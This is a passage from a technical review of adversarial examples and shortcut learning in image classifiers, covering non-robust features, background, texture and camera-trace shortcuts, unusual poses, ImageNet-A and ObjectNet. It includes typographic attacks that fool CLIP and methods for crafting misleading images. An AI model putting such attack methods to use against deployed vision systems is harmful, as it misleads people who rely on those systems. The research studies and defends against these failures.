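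Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might merely be copying the original one. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that the experiment also worked when the two networks had different designs, which rules out copying weights. The new network could still copy features, but these would help it label new photographs only if they were already predictive.

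Other adversarial examples don't seem to contain predictive features at all. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes that fool one network f while ten others, trained on the same task, still give the correct label y. The attack minimises

L(f, x, y_target) + averageᵢ L(fᵢ, x, y).

With an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the new attack fooled the network f on 98.6% of images, compared with 99.6% for PGD. Only 0.8% of its examples transferred to a freshly trained network, compared with 52.1% of the PGD examples. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of example. A network trained on the PGD examples reached 23.7% accuracy on normal test images, and one trained on the non-transferring examples reached 2.5%.

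Even the network trained on PGD examples relied heavily on visible content in this test. It gave 40.4% of test images the shifted label, nearly twice as many as it labelled correctly. With L2 changes, the figures were 27.3% shifted and 33.2% correct. The method of making the changes evidently affects how much a network learns from non-robust features when visible features compete with them.

Nakkiran also built a task in which the data contain no obvious fragile pattern. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can solve it and resist very large changes. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped the predicted class of almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier,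 so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can arise in this way and say they never meant to claim that the data are the only cause. They argue that better models won't eliminate adversarial examples as long as fragile patterns in the data help models predict labels. They also point out that Nakkiran's non-transferring examples were useless for training, as one would expect if transfer depends on predictive features.

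The formal definition is harder to defend. Nakkiran objects that any robust feature has a non-robust counterpart with the same values on all the real data, so every data set contains non-robust features by definition. The case for the theory rests on the training experiments, which show that networks learn non-robust features and that these features help them classify new images.

### Do these features help with anything else?

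Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary classification. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using Ilyas and colleagues' method and trained networks on them with three techniques that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered copies of an image as the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached when the same kind of network was trained on the original images.

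The worst-case value of this ratio across the three techniques and ordinary training was 0.791 for the robust data and 0.307 for the non-robust data. Adversarial examples also transferred well between ordinary classifiers of different designs, but poorly between networks trained with different techniques. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

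This narrows the theory but doesn't refute it, because the features do predict labels on new images, and the original definition requires only that. The ratio may also be low because the other techniques don't preserve these features well. Training a network to fill in missing patches does little to make it retain a pattern that barely affects the picture, even if that pattern predicts the label.

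### Bugs in one network

Ordinary attacks could use shared features, quirks of one network, or both. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated the proportions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They attacked one network and showed the original and altered images to four others of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. They measured how much the four networks' average class probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, and divided this by the typical distance between two normal images from the classes involved.

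A score near 1 means the four networks respond to the altered image as if it belonged to a different class. A score near 0 means their outputs hardly changed, so the attack exploited a weakness in one network. Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10.

| L∞ budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
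|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Bugs are common when the attacker can make only very small changes. At the usual limit of 8/255, nearly every successful attack on the ordinary network also affected the other four. Against the adversarially trained network, features dominated to the same extent only when the attacker could make much larger changes.

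Bugs are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images, as they had done with normal images during training. Images from an ordinary PGD attack kept the attacker's target label 95.1% of the time. When the researchers did the same to a separate set of images, made with Nakkiran's method so that they would not transfer, 85.7% went back to the original image's label.

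Reducing bugs doesn't necessarily make the features more robust. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network towards weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. At a budget of 1/255, it cut the share of low-scoring attacks from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But an attacker still needed an average change of about 3/255 to manipulate the predictive features, the same as for an ordinary network, compared with about 13/255 after adversarial training.

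Crawford and colleagues also repeated the "robust" data set experiment under an L∞ attack. With perturbations of up to 3/255, the network trained on that data had 42.2% robust accuracy, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At 8/255, its robust accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Li and colleagues had also found little robustness when they tested such networks with AutoAttack.

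Fewer than 10% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.10, so bugs don't explain this gap. Crawford and colleagues argue that the network had gone back to non-robust features. A training image can contain a robust feature, such as the outline of a wing, but the network may still detect it by adding up many fragile patterns. The original experiment therefore shows that changing the data can improve robustness, but it doesn't replace adversarial training.

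The metric assumes that anything that affects four networks of the same design is a feature of the data, although such networks might also share quirks that come from their design. Crawford and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs, and they note that the assumption may fail for other designs and data.

### Help and harm on images that nobody attacked

Non-robust features also occur outside everyday photographs. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five small medical data sets. Networks trained only on the relabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers chose the target classes at random, so some of this accuracy could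 come from the kind of leakage Goh measured.

Mouton and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which largely drop non-robust features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links this loss to less overlap among the features a network stores. On normal test images, the ordinary networks were more accurate, with 88.55% against 76.08% on tissue slides and 82.90% against 72.60% on retinal scans. When the researchers blurred the images, added noise or changed the contrast, the ordinary networks' accuracy fell to 24.89% on tissue slides and 27.72% on retinal scans, while the adversarially trained ones kept 45.78% and 60.90%. The pneumonia X-rays were an exception to this pattern. The study used artificial corruptions, so it didn't test real changes such as a hospital changing its scanner.

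Fragile patterns may also mislead a network on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In one pair of ResNet-50 networks, the ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of the images, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 4.28%. Across several designs and two kinds of adversarial training with small perturbation budgets, the adversarially trained network alone was right on between 4.3% and 5.0% of the images.

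Zhang and colleagues then removed fine detail from the 4.28% of images that only the robust network had labelled correctly. The ordinary network now labelled 31.8% of them correctly. This fits the idea that fine patterns had caused its errors, but it had started with every one of these images wrong, so no change could have lowered its accuracy. Other tests suggest that the patterns depend on their surroundings. When the researchers moved the fine detail from these images onto other photographs, the wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of cases. Cropping 2% off the edges removed about a third of the images from the group, but a similar number of new ones joined it.

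### What people can see after all

The patterns may have some meaning to people. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) averaged the changes computed on 270 networks, using ten noisy copies of each image. Averaging cancels features peculiar to one network and keeps those the networks share. The researchers inverted the results and made them more visible, then asked 12 people to label each one from a list of 20 class names. After the researchers dropped the best and worst scores in each group, average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

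However, these changes were not aimed at any particular class, and people recognised a faint negative of the original object in them. An attack that weakens the visible evidence for a car will naturally contain the outline of a car. The experiment shows that some attacks act on visible features, but not that people can recognise the patterns that networks associate with a wrong class.

Other studies tested whether people can guess the label a network will give an adversarial image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports reliable agreement between people and networks, but *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement fell to near chance under tighter controls. Many of the images were synthetic patterns such as television static, so the results have limited bearing on small changes to photographs.

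In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether photographs altered to fool image classifiers also mislead people. They computed changes that fooled ten networks at once, after adding a layer that imitates the blurring in the human eye. Each pixel could change by up to 32/255 of its range, which is enough for people to notice. Each of 38 people saw an image for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Most made more errors on the altered images than on the originals. They also tended to make more errors on the altered images than on control images, for which the researchers flipped the same change upside down before adding it. This suggests that the extra errors weren't only due to poorer image quality.

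In another test, neither available answer was correct, and people chose the class the attack targeted more often than chance. People with no time limit generally still recognised the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that longer viewing may let the brain use feedback connections, which these networks lack.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. They showed people two altered copies of one photograph, such as an omelette, each pushed towards a different wrong class, and asked which copy looked more like a cat. Both copies show the same object, so the object itself gives no reason to prefer either one, and even a weak influence from the altered pixels can show up in the answers.

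When each pixel could change by at most 2/255, people chose the copy that the attack favoured on 52% of trials, against 50% by chance. The effect was statistically reliable across 389 participants, and it grew when larger changes were allowed. A network not used to compute the changes made the expected choice 85.3% of the time. Human vision therefore responds to some of the same patterns, but gives them far less weight than the object itself.

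## Accidental correlations in the training data

A network can also learn patterns that people can see but would never use to define a class. Grass, for example, helps predict the label "cow" only because photos of cows usually show grass too. A cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means, is called a shortcut.

Some shortcuts are less obvious than grass. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, mention graffiti, which often appears on the freight cars in ImageNet, and watermarks, which often appear on pictures of cardboard boxes in LAION, a collection of billions of captioned web images. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, point to pneumonia detectors that relied on markers specific to one hospital and then did badly at other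 hospitals.

To exploit a shortcut, an attacker finds the cue and either adds it to a picture of something else or removes it from a picture of the object it usually appears with. The attacker doesn't need gradients or access to the weights. The change is usually far larger than a per-pixel limit such as 8/255 allows, but a cow on a beach still looks like a cow to a person, so the picture is still an adversarial example.

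### When the best classifier is wrong

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of cows, 950 on grass and 50 on sand, and 1,000 of camels, 950 on sand and 50 on grass. The network can also use the animal's shape, but blur, distance and odd angles make it mistake one animal's shape for the other's in 10% of the photographs on each background.

In the photographs with sand, the network detects a cow's shape in 45 of the 50 cows (90%) and 95 of the 950 camels (10%). The odds for these photographs are 19 to 9 in favour of "camel", so the most accurate classifier for this data gives that answer with a confidence of 19/28, or about 68%. The background favours "camel" by 19 to 1 and the shape favours "cow" by 9 to 1, and multiplying the odds for each cue gives the same result.

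That answer is wrong for a real cow on a beach, but more training on the same photographs wouldn't correct it, because a classifier that answered "cow" here would make more mistakes on the training distribution. With only these two cues, the best classifier always follows the background. It scores 95% on an ordinary test set, compared with 90% for one that uses only shape. If an attacker puts every animal on the wrong background, the background classifier's accuracy falls to 0%, while the shape classifier still scores 90%.

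Removing the background cue does less damage than reversing it. Against a plain grey wall, the network has only the animal's shape to go on, and the odds are 9 to 1 for "cow". Other cues can also outweigh the shortcut. If the network learned to identify the animal by its coat with 80% reliability, independently of the other cues, a cow's shape and coat together would outweigh the sand, with odds of 36 to 19 for "cow".

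The outcome therefore depends on which cues a network has learned, and networks tend to learn simple cues first. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9 when the digits' colour also predicted the answer. The networks learned to use colour quickly and came to rely mainly on shape only later. Adding random noise to the images increased their reliance on colour, and training on smaller batches reduced it. Their theory assumes that a network has separate parts for the shortcut and the correct cue, which may not be true of large classifiers.

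### Finding the cue

Some shortcuts, such as using grass to recognise cows, are easy to guess, but researchers can also search for them systematically. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), Wang, Moayeri and colleagues identified the five internal units of an adversarially trained network that contributed most to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. People looked at the photographs that activated each unit most strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and judged whether the unit responded to the object or to something else. Of the 5,000 pairs of class and unit, 630 were shortcuts, spread over 357 classes. For example, the network used water to recognise otters.

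The researchers then ranked the photographs in each of these classes by how strongly the shortcut cues appeared. All 89 models they tested were less accurate overall on photographs where the cues were weak. The classes with the largest accuracy gaps also tended to be the same from model to model, so Wang, Moayeri and colleagues concluded that these biases depend far more on the training data than on the training method. An attacker can therefore expect a cue found in one network to work on others trained on the same data. Retraining only the last layer on photographs with weak cues reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy.

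One dataset can contain several shortcuts. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) compared the image regions that three models used: the model under inspection, one trained on balanced data for the same task, and one trained to predict a suspected cue. They treated regions that the inspected model shared with the cue predictor, after allowing for the balanced model, as signs of a shortcut. In five datasets, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, they found several distinct patterns with different error rates. The method only works if the auditor already suspects a particular cue, such as a patient's sex.

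### New places and swapped backgrounds

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measured how well classifiers recognise animals in new locations. The pictures came from twenty camera traps, which photograph wildlife automatically from a fixed position, so each camera's background hardly changes. Classifiers mislabelled 19.06% of test pictures from locations in the training data and 41.04% from new ones.

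Cropping the pictures to the animal more than halved these error rates, to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. The rate at new locations was still more than twice the rate at familiar ones, perhaps partly because the crops kept some background. But locations also differ in light, camera angle and the mix of species, so the gap between them does not measure reliance on backgrounds alone. *WildIng* (2026), which uses the same dataset, lists poor light, motion blur and vegetation in front of the animal among its difficulties.

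A cleaner test keeps the object and changes only the background. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They found that networks could often name the class from the background alone. They also compared accuracy on two sets of pasted images. In one, each object's new background came from another photograph of the same class, and in the other it came from a random class. Both sets contain the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy, called the background gap, shows how much the network depends on a matching background.

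For an ordinary ResNet-50, Moayeri and colleagues found a gap equal to 9.7% of its accuracy on the matching set. This gap is an average over random backgrounds, so an attacker who tried many backgrounds and kept the most misleading one would lower accuracy further. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) instead puts cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or random noise to test what the object contributes by itself.

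### Texture and written words

Networks also recognise animals by their skin and fur, sometimes more than by their outline. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 labelled the result "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. People shown images with such conflicting cues mostly went by shape.

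Texture is a less clear-cut shortcut than grass because wrinkled grey skin is a property of elephants, but the network gives it too much weight compared with the rest of the animal. Geirhos and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on Stylized-ImageNet, a repainted version of ImageNet in which texture no longer reveals the class. The network then learned to use shape, so its original preference came from the data rather than from a limit of its design.

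Words written in a picture can determine its label regardless of the object shown. CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, learns from web images and their captions to represent each image and its caption by similar vectors. To classify a picture, a user supplies a list of possible labels, and CLIP picks the label whose vector is closest to the picture's. Signs, packaging and book covers often contain the same words as the caption, so reading helps CLIP match images to captions.

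*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) showed how to exploit such correlations with a "typographic attack". When "iPod" was written eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP labelled it "iPod" with 95.5% confidence and gave "meerkat" 0.2%. CLIP also labelled an apple "iPod" when a handwritten note with that word was stuck to it. The choice of labels partly explains these errors, since neither "apple" nor "iPod" fully describes an apple with a note on it. More carefully worded labels reduce the errors.

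The weakness extends beyond one early model. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), the accuracy of 99 vision-language models dropped by an average of 26% on SCAM, a benchmark of real-world typographic attacks.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of CLIP that process writing in images. They studied attention heads in the last fifth of the network's layers. These heads gather information from different patches of an image. The researchers split each head's output into simpler patterns and collected the images that activated each pattern. For some heads, these images had little in common except that they contained writing. The researchers then stopped those heads from passing information from the image patches to the vector that CLIP uses for classification.

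The table shows average accuracy for five CLIP models of different sizes. In the last column, the researchers switched off a head only when it was unusually active.

| Test images | Unmodified CLIP | Reading heads always off | Reading heads off when unusually active |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, no attack | 81.5% | 80.5% | 81.4% |
| RTA-100, attacked | 55.1% | 69.9% | 67.7% |
| Disentangling, attacked | 45.6% | 82.4% | 76.8% |
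| PAINT, attacked | 55.1% | 70.9% | 68.4% |
| ImageNet-100-Text-D, attacked | 57.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% |

The test sets contain different images, so the drop in accuracy from the first row to the others doesn't exactly measure how much the words reduced accuracy. The comparison within each row is fair, though, and switching off a few heads recovered much of the lost accuracy. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that a similar change to the image encoders of larger vision-language models also improved their answers to questions about attacked images. However, Liu and colleagues did not design any of their attack images to defeat the defence, and an attacker who knew about it might find words or layouts that the remaining heads still respond to.

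### Traces of the camera and the file format

Some shortcuts are invisible. Saving a photograph as a JPEG file discards fine detail and leaves faint patterns in the pixels that depend on the compression settings. Lenses and sensors leave traces too. If people tend to photograph or process one class differently from another, these traces help predict the label.

Stojnić and colleagues measured such links with Cramér's V, a statistic that runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.047 between JPEG settings and class in the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Both associations are weak, but networks trained on the larger version consistently responded more to JPEG settings. The training methods also differed slightly, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the stronger correlation caused the difference.

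The researchers therefore controlled the correlation themselves. They defined 22 JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. The setting is unrelated to the class at p = 0%, and it narrows the possible classes from 1,000 to about 45 at p = 100%. They trained a separate ResNet-50 for each of several values of p.

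On the original test photographs, accuracy hardly changed while the correlation was weak, but fell further as the correlation grew. On test photographs recompressed by the same rule as the training images, accuracy rose. A developer who tested the network only on data with the same bias would have thought the bias was helping. At p = 100%, the network's internal representations of two sample classes were almost completely mixed, and the images were separated by JPEG setting rather than by class.

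Networks trained with strong JPEG correlations also became more sensitive to traces of resizing and of the camera's make, although the researchers had not linked either of these to the classes. An ordinary network picks up such traces in its early layers and gradually discards them in later ones, but these networks kept them.

Stojnić and colleagues took about 40 million LAION images that still included their camera settings and sorted them by caption into 6,238 topics. Football pictures, for example, tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The researchers selected three sets of 6.4 million images, in which the correlations between topic and camera settings were 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396, and trained a network on each with CLIP's method. Camera type interfered most with the network trained on the most correlated set, which was also the least accurate at recognising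 objects.

Two remedies reduced this sensitivity in a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. The first blurred training images, changed their colours and turned some grey. The second added a layer to the finished network and trained it to make the JPEG setting harder for a second model to predict. To measure sensitivity to processing, the researchers classified each test image by its most similar training images. They compared accuracy when the correct class shared the test image's processing with accuracy when the wrong classes did. The camera test was similar but used image retrieval. The last three columns give the differences in percentage points, so lower numbers are better.

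| Remedy | Accuracy | Effect of JPEG setting | Effect of resizing | Effect of camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Altered training images | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Altering the training images also raised accuracy on unusual test sets, from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renditions of objects and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Some of that gain may come from training on grey images, which should help with black-and-white sketches regardless of camera traces.

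These tests are not quite attacks, because the researchers changed how the comparison images were processed and arranged which ones matched the test image, while a real attacker normally controls only the test image. Even with this extra control, the largest effect under ordinary training was 4.2 points, whereas a small gradient-based attack can bring accuracy close to zero.

### Does biased data cause adversarial examples?

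Some researchers have argued that networks are vulnerable to small changes to an image because they rely on accidental correlations that an attacker can manipulate. If so, adversarial training, which makes small changes less effective, should also make networks rely less on these correlations. Moayeri and colleagues found that it often makes networks rely on them more.

They began with a linear model that predicts a number from "core" features, which determine the answer, and "spurious" ones, which are only correlated with it. For normally distributed data, they showed that adversarial training minimises

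c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²,

where σ² is the ordinary expected squared error, θ is the list of weights, and c₁ and c₂ are constants of about 0.80 and 0.36. The term ε‖θ‖_q is the furthest an attacker with budget ε can move the prediction. The norm q depends on the attack. For an L2 attack it is the L2 norm of the weights, and for an L∞ attack it is the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious one always agree in the training data. A model will make the same predictions on normal data whether it puts a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each. The L2 norm of the weights is 1 in the first case and about 0.71 in the second, so spreading the weight makes an L2 attack about 29% less effective. The spurious feature helps because the attacker has to spread a limited budget over more inputs.

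Under an L∞ attack this advantage disappears, because the absolute weights add up to 1 either way. But if the spurious feature varies three times as much as the core one, the model can use it alone with a weight of 1/3, so the attacker can move the prediction only a third as far. L∞ training therefore favours a spurious feature when it varies more than the core feature.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten trained against L2 attacks and ten against L∞ attacks. On ImageNet-9, nine of the L2 networks and five of the L∞ networks had a larger background gap than ordinary networks of the same kind. The relative gap was 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained with the largest L2 budget and 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, where 95% of the training images show land birds on land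 or waterbirds on water. All ten L2 networks and six of the L∞ networks lost more accuracy than ordinary ones when the background didn't match the bird.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, which could make a network look worse on any unusual test, so the researchers divided each network's accuracy on two other test sets by its accuracy on ImageNet. On images with added noise or blur, which leave the link between object and background intact, this ratio was about the same for all the networks. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places, the ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. This supports the idea that these networks depend more on context, although ObjectNet also changes the objects' viewpoint and rotation.

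An accidental correlation can even protect a network from attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images, mostly red for five of the classes and mostly green for the other five. They trained networks on these images with standard training, then attacked them on test images with the same tints. Accuracy under attack rose with the strength of the correlation between tint and class, by up to four times as much as accuracy without an attack.

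The size of the tint may explain this. It added 0.25 to one colour channel, about eight times the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, so an attacker within that budget couldn't remove it, and a network could still use it to rule out half the classes. An attacker who was free to recolour the image could swap red for green and make the network rule out the correct class.

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found conditions under which adversarial training helps. They used artificial data with one core feature and one spurious feature, and varied how often the two agreed and how easily each separated the classes. They trained a linear classifier, used it to compute attacks on the training data, and trained a second classifier on the attacked data. They tested the classifiers on data where the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

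When the correlation was moderate, L∞ attacks during training usually made the second classifier more accurate on the new data. When the correlation was strong, they helped only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. If the spurious feature was easier to separate, both L2 and L∞ attacks made the classifier worse. Standard adversarial training, which recomputes the attacks at every step, gave similar results.

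These conditions may explain why half the L∞ networks in the ImageNet-9 test did not have larger background gaps. But the experiments used only two-dimensional data and linear classifiers, and the researchers say that it is hard to measure how separable features are in real images. Their results show that adversarial training doesn't always increase reliance on shortcuts, but we can't use them to predict its effect on a particular image classifier.

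### Large changes and small ones

Biased data explains attacks that replace one visible cue with another, such as a new background, the wrong skin texture or a misleading word. These attacks work because the network relies on a correlation that holds in its training data, and the attacker breaks it. They should become weaker when developers remove that correlation from the data, as they did when Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet.

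Attacks within a small perturbation budget need another explanation. A change of 8/255 per pixel can't make grass look like sand to a human. It might make a network respond as if the grass were sand, but only if the network detects grass through patterns that are easy to disturb. The biased data would then explain why the network relies on grass, but not why its grass detector is so fragile.

Camera and compression traces fall between these cases, because they are both accidental and invisible. They could make up some of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found, but Stojnić and colleagues did not measure how many. They are unlikely to explain all of the vulnerability. Nakkiran's black and white images contained no accidental cue to exploit, and the vulnerability came from fitting wrong labels. MNIST digits have no scenery behind them either, and Szegedy and colleagues still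 fooled every digit classifier they tried.

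## Cases missing from the training data

Besides learning shortcuts from accidental cues in the training data, a network can make errors on cases the data lack, such as buses lying on their side. If one in every 1,000 photographs of school buses shows an overturned one, a network trained on ImageNet's roughly 1,300 photographs per class would see about one overturned bus. Getting that image right would barely lower the average loss over more than a million images. The usual test set has only 50 photographs per class, so there is a 95% chance that it contains no overturned bus and can't reveal the problem.

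The label that the network gives an overturned bus depends on how it generalises from upright ones. The label may be right, but if it is wrong, training does little to correct it. An attacker can look for errors in such cases and doesn't need to hide the change in pose, because a person still sees a bus.

### Familiar objects in unusual poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) ran this kind of search with computer graphics. They rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a fire truck and a school bus, against a plain background. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, labelled 83% of ordinary views correctly. The researchers then changed only the pose, which is set by three numbers for position and three for rotation. For the median object, the network was right in 3.09% of randomly chosen poses.

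That figure overstates the weakness, because some random poses put the object so far away that it looks tiny, and Alcorn and colleagues describe labelling arbitrary poses as an ill-posed task. A fairer test started from poses the network had labelled correctly and changed one pose parameter at a time. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically between 8 and 10 degrees, depending on the axis.

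Changing pixels at random is a poor attack, but random search works well when the attacker has only six numbers to choose. When the target was one of the 50 most common wrong labels for an object, random search produced that label 78% of the time, and following estimated gradients did so 92% of the time.

The poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled AlexNet in 99.9% of cases and ResNet-50 in 99.4%. AlexNet mislabelled 99.67% of random poses anyway, so these rates are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. The wrong labels are better evidence, because 27.7% of ResNet-50's errors matched the label Inception-v3 had given, out of 1,000 possible labels. Both networks learned from the same photographs, and they seem to treat some of the poses missing from those photographs in the same way.

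Later networks handle rotation better. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on choosing between two labels for a rotated object. People with unlimited time were right 98.9% of the time, and SWAG, the best of five image classifiers, was right 70.1% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The researchers had picked almost half of the rotated images because another network failed on them, and SWAG scored 82% on the rest. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model trained on both images and text, scored 97.7% on all the rotated images, so the weakness isn't common to all neural networks. People made many more mistakes when they saw each image for only 40 milliseconds.

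Recognising a whole scene from a new angle remains hard for some models. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna identified every scene shown from the original viewpoint, but only 31% when the viewpoint had turned by 45 degrees or more, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

### Ordinary photographs that fool classifiers

Searching through enough photographs can reveal such failures without graphics software. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built a test set called ImageNet-A by downloading pictures of 200 ImageNet classes and keeping only those that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. They discarded a picture if the network classified any of ten crops correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. People then selected clear images of a single object.

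The researchers started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. They kept the 8,925 that the networks got wrong, then limited how often the same confusion could appear, which left 1,452. People chose 80 of those. The full set has 7,500 unaltered photographs. In one series of a swimming alligator, the predicted label changed from frame to frame and included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A, while classifiers usually score at least 90% on ordinary photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%. The selection of images guaranteed a low score for ResNet-50, but other designs also did badly. A much deeper ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, and DeiT-base, a transformer, scored 28.2%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.68%, so resistance to tiny changes did not help it classify these images.

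ImageNet-A shows that the failures exist, but it cannot be used to estimate how common they are because of how its images were selected. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, avoided this problem by choosing the conditions at random, without looking at any model's answers. They asked thousands of paid workers to photograph household objects at home, and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. They collected 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

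On those shared classes, six well-known classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 was right 29% of the time. In a small pilot study, people who were asked which objects were present scored about 95%. ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst backgrounds, 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and 15 points between the best and worst viewpoints.

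Borji (2020) pointed out in *ObjectNet Dataset* that some of the drop occurred because many of the photographs contain several objects, while the classifier must name just one. Cropping to the intended object raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points, and for bananas from 27% to 70%. Borji also found some wrong labels and some objects that people can hardly recognise, but still estimated that accuracy would remain at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet.

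Classifiers have since improved a great deal on both tests, so the gaps that these tests exposed in 2019 were not permanent. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) compared 962 models and found that 801 of them scored below 30% on ImageNet-A. But once accuracy on ImageNet passed 80%, ImageNet-A scores rose quickly. In 2022, CoCa, which Google trained on billions of captioned or labeled images, reached 90.2% on ImageNet-A and 82.7% on ObjectNet.

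### What the leading models still get wrong

Today's leading models are far more capable, but a search can still find simple questions they get wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Like the builders of ImageNet-A, they chose questions that models had already failed, keeping those that drew at least one wrong answer from a panel of mostly older models.

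The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The table gives results for the highest-scoring model from each of three companies.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, mathematics and algorithms | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
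| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

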